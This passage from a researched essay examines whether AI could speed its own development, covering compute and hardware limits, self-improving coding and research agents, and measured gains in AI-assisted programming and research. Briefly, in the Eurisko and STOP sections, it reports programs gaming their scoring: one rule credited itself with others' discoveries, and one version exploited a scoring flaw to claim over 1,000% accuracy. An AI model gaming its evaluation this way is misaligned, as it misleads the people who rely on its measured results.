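| Compute for the largest training runs | 5 times | 5 months | since 2020 |

Training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips for a while if developers use a larger share of the world's chips for one run, or let it run longer. The longest runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year. Developers cannot keep lengthening them, because a run that took several years would finish on outdated chips.

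### Why computers stopped getting faster clocks

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In the early 1990s desktop processors took around 50 million steps a second, and by 2004 they took more than 3 billion. Twenty years later the fastest took only about 6 billion.

The obstacle to faster chips was heat. A chip's power use rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Until the early 2000s, engineers could lower the voltage whenever they made transistors smaller, so faster chips did not get much hotter. That stopped working around 2005, because transistors that run on very low voltages leak current even when switched off. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and used the extra ones to do more calculations at the same time.

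That suits neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications that can be done at the same time. A developer can spread them over thousands of circuits on a chip and over thousands of chips. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues examined about 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and found that the speed of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to March 2025. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, and so did the speed of each chip. Summit, the leader in 2019, had 27,648 chips. By March 2025 xAI's Colossus had 200,000, which cost about $7 billion.

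Some of the speed-up came from less precise arithmetic. Over the same period, developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit ones. This source of speed will run out, because halving 8 bits three more times leaves only one bit.

### How much of the growth companies bought

Companies spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, both in 2025 dollars. Their spending grew 16-fold and, by Epoch AI's figures, performance per dollar grew 2.5-fold, so the computing power they bought grew 40-fold (16 × 2.5). Higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, measured in doublings, because a 16-fold increase is four doublings and a 2.5-fold increase is about one and a third.

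| Period | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1 times | 1.23 times | 3.8 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.63 times | 1.91 times | 3.1 times |
| First quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 16 times | 2.5 times | 40 times |

In 2025, better chips contributed more than spending did, because Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, came to account for most sales. But a new generation does not arrive every year, so one good year is weak evidence of the long-term trend.

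How much searching for the software is possible depends heavily on how long spending keeps rising. The smaller illustration of evolution's search in the previous section came to 10³¹ FLOP. A training run would reach that size in about six years if runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, but in about 25 years if budgets stayed fixed and only price-performance improved. Reaching the larger illustration, 3 × 10³⁷ FLOP, would take about 15 years with fivefold growth and about 62 with fixed budgets.

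Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year. If total AI spending rose that fast while the world economy grew by 3% a year, it would pass a tenth of world output in under five years and exceed all of it in a little over nine. The growth therefore has to slow well before then unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

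*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes one model in which better AI raises economic output, and the extra output pays for more chips. The paper also warns that limited power, limited capital or slow economic growth could hold computing back.

Leading developers could postpone their own slowdown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing each year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their computing could grow only about as fast as the world's total.

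### Power, memory, factories, money and neighbours

In 2025, electricity looked like the tightest limit on hardware growth. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if trends continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought companies could probably obtain the chips and the money. But no existing industrial site used that much power, so developers might have to divide a training run among several sites.

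So far, the power supply has not stopped the largest sites from growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites are now close to 1 GW, so at that rate the largest would pass 9 GW in 2029, about a year earlier than Pilz and colleagues calculated. A company can build a gigawatt site in about two years. Worldwide, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as New York state.

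By 2026 memory had become a more immediate problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Soto, Thieu and Allen describe this memory as becoming a binding constraint as models grow (*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, 2026). Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the type of memory in these stacks, and most of the high-bandwidth kind. With so few suppliers, buyers cannot easily switch when one runs short.

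The processors depend on even fewer companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A new factory takes years to build, so output cannot respond quickly to a sudden rise in demand, but it can jump when manufacturers switch to a better design. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped in the quarter doubled to two million H100 equivalents. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

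In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that five of the largest cloud companies would start investing more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings or raise money from others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, because Anthropic attracted nearly $50 billion of loans for a building programme it announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

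Lenders made those loans largely because a supplier that profits from the sale took on some of the risk. Investors lent $30 billion to buy chips for Anthropic with a promise from Broadcom, which helps make the chips, to cover much of any loss. They lent only $4.5 billion without that promise, and charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. If AI revenue disappointed, suppliers might stop making such promises just when developers needed them most.

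Local opposition could also slow building. Residents object to data centres because of noise, water use and the possible effect on their electricity bills, and a council can refuse a permit however much money a company has. The company then usually looks for another site, but sites with a large power connection are scarce. Local opposition therefore tightens the electricity limit, though it is unlikely to stop growth everywhere.

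### Twenty watts and a gigawatt

The largest data centres run on nearly 1 GW, which would power about 50 million brains at 20 watts each. Such a site uses as much energy in about 11 seconds as a brain uses in 18 years.

The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, which equals 1.5 million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. At that rate, matching one brain would take roughly 670 watts rather than a gigawatt.

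| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Power at Colossus 2's efficiency |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 7 watts |
| 10¹⁵ | 670 watts |
| 10¹⁷ | 67,000 watts |

Whether the machine is more efficient than the brain depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody yet knows. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, the machine is already more efficient, but at the top it uses over 3,000 times as much power as the brain.

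The brain shows that physics allows a 20-watt device with all of a brain's abilities. Whether silicon can get there is less certain. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved by 34% a year. At that rate, getting from 670 watts to 20 would take about 12 years. But a 670-watt machine would be useful long before then, since it draws less power than many electric kettles.

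### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what a slowdown would do to AI progress. They measured progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate. In their model,

growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in algorithmic efficiency).

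Here γ is an elasticity. Their estimate of about 0.45 means that a 1% increase in training compute raises the time horizon by about 0.45%. Improvements in algorithms come from experiments, so the model also assumes that

growth in algorithmic efficiency = r × growth in experimental compute.

The cited estimate of r is about 0.95. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute (0.45 × (1 + 0.95)). Whatever the exact numbers, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

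Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ mainly in size and share nearly the same training methods. Each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. This pattern held fairly well over a 10,000-fold range of compute, although the gains shrank somewhat for the largest models.

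They then used OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves their forecast for models that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. Models that complete 80% of such tasks are delayed by seven years. The more demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the shrinking gains in the largest models are real, even models that complete week-long tasks half the time arrive seven years late instead of two. The past trend in these forecasts ends in 2025, so the lengths of the delays are more informative than the dates.

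Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that only compute limits progress in algorithms, so extra researchers, human or machine, make no difference. If the model includes human researchers, the result changes only slightly: halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their main model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Their forecast therefore shows how much a slowdown in compute growth would hold back progress if self-programming did not help, but it cannot be evidence that self-programming won't help.

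*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reaches the milder conclusion that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and that developers will make up part of the loss by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reach tens of hours. A later section discusses whether scarce compute would block that automated research.

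### Machines that help to design chips

AI could also make hardware improve faster. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning program could lay out the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has since used the program, now called AlphaChip, for several generations of its AI chips, and says the program's layouts need a few per cent less wiring than its engineers' layouts. Other specialists disputed the original comparison. When one group tried to reproduce the method, older techniques often did better, though Google replied that the group had not trained the program properly first.

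In a second, smaller example from 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test code, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a forthcoming Google chip. Google reported that the standard design software had independently found the same saving at a later stage. Both systems did real engineering work, but neither result comes close to the annual improvement in price-performance, which has been 49%.

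The bigger difficulty is that new chips take a long time to produce, even once they are designed. Suppose a chip takes 18 months to design and another 12 to manufacture, test and produce in quantity. If AI made the design instant, the cycle would still take 12 months. A program that rewrites its own search tool, by contrast, can test the new version the same afternoon. Hardware gains also arrive unevenly. According to the sales figures, price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

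Unlike a new factory, a better chip design can raise the output of existing factories. If it gets 20% more computing from the same area of silicon, every factory that makes the chip in effect produces 20% more. Cutting the design cycle from 30 months to 12 would also allow 20 generations of chips in 20 years instead of eight. But part of each generation's gain comes from better manufacturing, which faster design would not speed up, so the 20 generations would bring much less than two and a half times the progress of the eight.

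## What self-programming machines have done so far

Premise 3 of the argument is that machines will reprogram themselves, or program their successors, before they can do everything a brain does. This has already happened in a modest form. Several programs have rewritten their own code and become measurably better at writing software, while still lacking many of a brain's abilities. The more important questions are how large the improvements were and how much of itself each program could change.

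### Rules that rewrite rules

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began work in 1976 on Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb to make discoveries. One rule might be to look at extreme cases of any idea that had proved useful. Eurisko stored its rules in the same format as the ideas they worked on, so it could create new rules by applying its rules to each other or to themselves. It also gave each rule a score, which rose when the rule led to something valuable.

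Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game where players design a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. Its fleet won a national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. But Lenat had gone through the program's output each morning and thrown out the bad ideas, and he gave himself 60% of the credit.

Self-modification also caused trouble. One new rule quickly reached almost the highest possible score by looking for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of rules that had made them. Lenat had to put some of the code where the rules could not change it.

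Eurisko eventually stalled. It could rearrange the knowledge it had but had no good way to acquire more, so a person had to supply a great deal of it for each new subject. Lenat found this so laborious that he turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which in theory would never accept a useless change to its own code. One part of the machine works on a task while another searches for a mathematical proof that some rewrite would raise the machine's expected score. The rewrite can alter any of the code, including the part that searches for proofs. The machine makes the change only if it can prove that doing so is better than leaving the code alone.

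Such proofs are almost never available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool that runs tests, which seems obviously helpful to an agent that writes code but might hinder a model that works best with a different set-up. The only practical way to find out is to try it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible version of Schmidhuber's idea until there were agents based on language models.

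### Testing instead of proving

The newer systems make a change, test the result and keep it if it works. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. An improver is itself a program, so the researchers gave it its own code to improve. They scored each new improver by how well it improved solutions to a practice problem that involved finding a hidden pattern in strings of ones and zeros.

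With GPT-4 as the language model, four rounds produced an improver that beat the original on five problems not used in those rounds. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a logic puzzle that involves satisfying many conditions at once, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

With the weaker GPT-3.5, performance got worse on average, and only 12% of the runs produced an improvement of at least 3%. The model often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly, and a bad change to the improver also makes the next round worse. So this kind of self-improvement works only if the model is good enough to begin with.

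Zelikman and colleagues also ran into Eurisko's problem when one version of the program returned its answers in an unexpected format and a flaw in the scoring gave it an accuracy of more than 1,000%. They did not believe their system's designs were better than those of human experts, and they said the system fell short of full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same approach to a complete coding agent. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and repeatedly picks one to modify, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen version reads the logs of its own attempts at a programming test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Two versions in the line that led to the best agent did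 score worse, so a program that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. A high score is weaker evidence of ability when the system has used the same tasks to choose the best agent.

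Most of the changes were ordinary good engineering. The original agent could only view or replace a whole file, while later versions could work on a few lines. Later versions could also attempt a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt. These changes helped other models too. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the score on SWE-bench rose from 19% to 59.5%.

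Zhang and colleagues also tested whether self-modification was necessary. In a comparison run, the original agent did all the rewriting, and the gains tapered off quickly. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at making improvements. But the language model stayed the same throughout, and so did the code that managed the archive and chose which version to modify. One run took about two weeks.

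Several successors try to improve the search itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates a version by all its descendants as well as by its own score. Other systems, such as Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to make changes.

### AIDE², an agent that does AI research

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, selects its changes by skill at AI research rather than programming. Dhruv Srikanth and four colleagues describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. The system has two loops, one inside the other.

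In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code.

1. The agent receives some working code and a way to score it. For example, the code might train a model to make predictions, and the score might be the model's accuracy.
2. It edits the code, runs it and sees how well it does on public data.
3. It repeats this until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one version.
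4. An automatic grader scores that version on private data that the agent has never seen.

The agent goes through these steps for tasks in three areas: training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harnesses of other agents. Its grade is its average private score.

In the outer loop, a second agent tries to improve the research agent.

1. The second agent reads the research agent's code and the grades of earlier versions, and proposes a rewrite.
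2. The rewritten research agent goes through the inner loop on the same tasks, with the same budget.
3. If its grade is the best so far, the next rewrite starts from this version. If not, the previous best stays in place.

The budget is fixed, so an agent can't raise its grade by spending more. The private data also makes it harder to raise the grade by tuning the code to the public score.

In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had refined over two years. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the number of improvements in one run doesn't reliably predict the number in the next.

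The comparison with two years of human work is less dramatic than it sounds, because the starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent. Some of the rise may have come from regaining improvements that people had already made. The engineers' refined agent also did all the rewriting in these eight days, so the research agent got better but was not yet rewriting itself.

Two of the changes affected how the research agent used its budget. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring attempt, and included its entire history whenever it asked the language model for a new one. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and gives the model a short summary instead. On some tests the summary made a typical request about 50 times shorter, which left more money for further attempts. Another change, a rule to avoid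 picking an attempt that had scored well by luck, never altered the agent's choice when the researchers replayed it on the outside tests.

### Checking AIDE² on other tests

A system that keeps the best of 100 noisy grades partly selects for luck, so Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Higher scores are better on all four, but the scales differ.

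| Benchmark | Starting agent | After rewrite 47 | After rewrite 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (training models) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests, which is good evidence that the improvement was real. The evidence that it beat the engineers' agent is mixed. Their scores on FML-Bench are nearly the same, and the difference on MLE-Bench is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. The final agent was clearly better on ALE-Bench, but the engineers' agent did no better there than the starting agent, so it was a weak baseline for contest puzzles. The lead in weather forecasting is large, but it comes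 from a single task that each agent attempted three times.

The final agent also produced fewer speed-ups that failed in real use, although it had not been selected for this. In a separate test, the agents wrote small pieces of code for graphics chips and tried to make the code run faster. The researchers then put the code into real training programs and counted the cases in which it crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up. This happened in 55% of cases for the starting agent, 39% for the engineers' agent and 32% for the final agent.

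Only the harness changed during the search, not the language models. Every version of the research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, and the agent that rewrote them ran on Claude Opus 4.7. A better harness can still improve results a lot. On ALE-Bench, with $20 to spend per run, Gemini 3 Flash in the final harness scored 1,858, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 in the original harness scored 1,796. On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

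All five authors work for Weco, which built the system and uses the engineers' agent in its products. To show that this agent was a strong rival, they compared it with six others on FML-Bench. They left out the agent designed by the benchmark's creators, saying they wanted to compare it only with agents developed independently of the benchmark. An outside group would need to repeat the work before anyone could rely heavily on the exact figures.

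### Whether the improved agent was a better improver

For self-improvement to be recursive, a better research agent must also be good at making the next one. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the agent from rewrite 47 in charge of the outer loop. It rewrote copies of itself in three runs of 50 steps each. In three more runs, the engineers' agent rewrote the same starting code.

The self-rewriting runs ended with an average grade of 0.780, and the others with 0.782. The self-rewriting runs approached their final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, which could mean that the improved agent made improvements faster. But results varied so much between runs that the researchers called the test inconclusive, and said that doing enough further runs to settle the question would be too expensive.

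This is weaker support for recursion than the Darwin Gödel Machine provides, but the comparison was harder. Zhang and colleagues compared their improving agents with a deliberately simple original, while Weco compared its agents with a product that people had refined for two years. At least, a machine-made agent took over the outer loop without any obvious loss of quality. Nobody has yet shown that it did the job better than the agent that made it. A later section discusses whether such gains could build on one another.

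### Improving the training of models

A harness can only make better use of the model inside it. To produce a better model, a machine has to improve how developers train models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which found the saving in a chip circuit mentioned earlier, has improved training a little.

A person first gives AlphaEvolve a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that scores the result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve then picks a promising version from its database and gives it to a language model, along with other good versions and their scores. The model proposes edits, and AlphaEvolve runs the new program, scores it and adds it to the database. This method works only where a computer can do the scoring, so it can't be used for problems that need experiments by hand.

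AlphaEvolve has produced some original mathematics. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that can multiply two 4 × 4 grids of numbers with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for grids of complex numbers. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer for about 75% and beat it for about 20%.

The gains in training were smaller. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system sped up one frequently used calculation in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The calculation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even making it instant would have saved no more than that. By comparison, the compute for the largest training runs has been growing fivefold a year, or about 1% every two days. The system also found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers,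 and this freed 0.7% of the company's computing power.

Still, AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped train the kind of model it depends on. It also cut the work on such calculations from weeks of experts' time to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. In two days it had found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. These are the company's own accounts, which describe the system's successes but not how often it failed.

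Anthropic measures models' progress at this sort of work by giving them code that trains a small language model and asking them to make it run faster. Anthropic's best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026.

The size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code had. Engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains the largest models, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its own models 52 times faster. AlphaEvolve's 1% is a more realistic guide to how much one such improvement helps there. But Anthropic set the same kind of problem both times, so the change from 3 to 52 shows that in less than a year its models became much better at finding improvements where they existed.

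### Longer tasks

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tries to measure their ability across many tasks. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, then has models attempt the same ones. The time horizons in the table show how long people take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
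| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures are approximate. METR corrected the calculations behind the first two in March 2026, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also warns that it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, because its tests contain too few tasks that long. The last figure therefore shows that the model had exceeded what the test can measure, but not by how much.

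A horizon of 16 hours means that a model succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. The model may need much less time itself, and the figure does not mean that it can work unsupervised for 16 hours. If the work depends on ten such tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the model will complete all ten less than once in a thousand attempts. Someone who checks each result and asks for another attempt when one fails can do far better, provided that checking is quick.

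METR expected AI to automate much of AI research once it could do tasks that take people tens of hours, and the best models may already be close to that on METR's own tasks. But those tasks have clear goals and results that are easy to score, as do nearly all the problems on which self-programming machines have succeeded. A researcher deciding which question to study next has no such score, and may wait months to learn whether the choice was good.

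## How much faster AI research has become

Premise 4 of the argument is that self-programming makes AI research faster. The ideal test would run the same laboratory twice, with and without AI tools, and compare the resulting models. Nobody can do that, so researchers and companies instead measure how much code programmers write, how many tasks they finish, how much software they release, how much of the research AI carries out, and how quickly new models improve. The gains are largest for the amount of code written and mostly shrink for measures closer to how much AI itself improves.

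### Writing code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it released its numbers.

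The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of speed. If a programmer types half a line and AI correctly guesses the rest, AI has written half the code but saved only a few seconds. The eightfold increase in lines of code is a better measure, but only if each line is as useful as before.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, gives two main reasons why it may not be. First, AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same were true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would be only about 4.4 times as much useful code. Second, people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues have made a tool that draws how a project's tasks depend on one another.

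Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters, but he does not think the newer models are much wordier than earlier ones.

OpenAI publishes the code of Codex, its coding agent, so anyone can see who changed what and when. Epoch AI, an outside group, used this record to estimate output in hours of human work rather than lines of code. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. Nobody could do that much in a day without help, but the estimates are guesses by AI models, and they include any changes that nobody would have paid a person to make.

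### Finishing tasks

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR paid them $150 an hour for the work. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, because developers who chose for themselves might have saved AI for the tasks where it helped most.

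Developers took 19% longer on average to complete tasks with AI, though the data were consistent with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 39%. They believed AI had reduced their time by about 20%.

That August METR began a second trial with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result rules out a slowdown of up to 9%. METR thinks both figures probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some developers let an agent work on one task while they did another, so they could not say how long either had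 taken.

The second trial is therefore weak evidence of how much AI speeds developers up. Their reluctance to give up AI suggests that it helps them, but the first trial showed that people can badly misjudge whether it does.

Workers report larger gains in surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and distinguished the speed of their work from its value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may add little value to the project. The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

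Even the lower figures are doubtful, for several reasons. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

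Records of work don't depend on what people remember. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. No employee of the company took part in the analysis.

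The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave only about 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant, but the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

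The gain was 44% in code collections started since 2022 and 12% in older ones. This may help explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the developers worked on mature projects they already knew well.

The company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to check. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, which is some evidence that quality held up, but nobody measured what the extra code achieved.

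### Releasing software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer to measuring finished work. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

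| What the developers produced | Amount with AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits increased by 180%, but releases increased by only 30%. Counting releases may understate the gain, since each could contain more improvements than before, so Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch had not. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them.

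Microsoft supplied some of the data. It owns GitHub and sells an AI coding tool, so it would have wanted a larger effect on releases than the small one found.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do at each stage, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra AI output can make up for a shortage of this human effort. Zero means it can't make up for any of the shortage, and their estimate is 0.25. In a simple version of their model, where code and human effort initially matter equally, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

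Checking code by hand has also become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Better automatic checking would ease this constraint, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied, but AI researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

### Doing research

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj describes the scale used for this figure in *AI is now building AI*. It runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works without people. At level 3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3.

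None had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a system at that level would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. So a task that Claude "leads" might begin with a researcher asking it to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The researcher has still chosen the problem and has to supervise the answer.

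The 26% is a share of the work and cannot be converted directly into a speed. If those tasks used to take 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be 1.35 times as fast. In practice, people spend some time supervising those tasks, but Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so outsiders cannot easily check the result. Anthropic also had reasons to favor a high figure, which would make it look advanced to investors and support its call for slower AI development.

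OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. A system that often needs help can still save researchers time, but much less than if it worked unaided.

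OpenAI is certainly using AI much more in its research. Cunningham and colleagues cite its statement that the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. This shows that OpenAI considers the models worth a lot of scarce computing, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up research, and the share may have started out tiny.

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but these failures fit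 the wider pattern of agents managing the programming and falling short on the research.

Anthropic also has some evidence that models are getting better at research judgement. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing good next steps is useful, but it is a smaller job than taking a new question to a result that experts accept.

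Anthropic's employees reported a much larger gain in a March 2026 internal poll, with a median estimate that AI had multiplied their output by four. METR's trials and survey are good reasons to discount that estimate. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

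### From more code to faster progress
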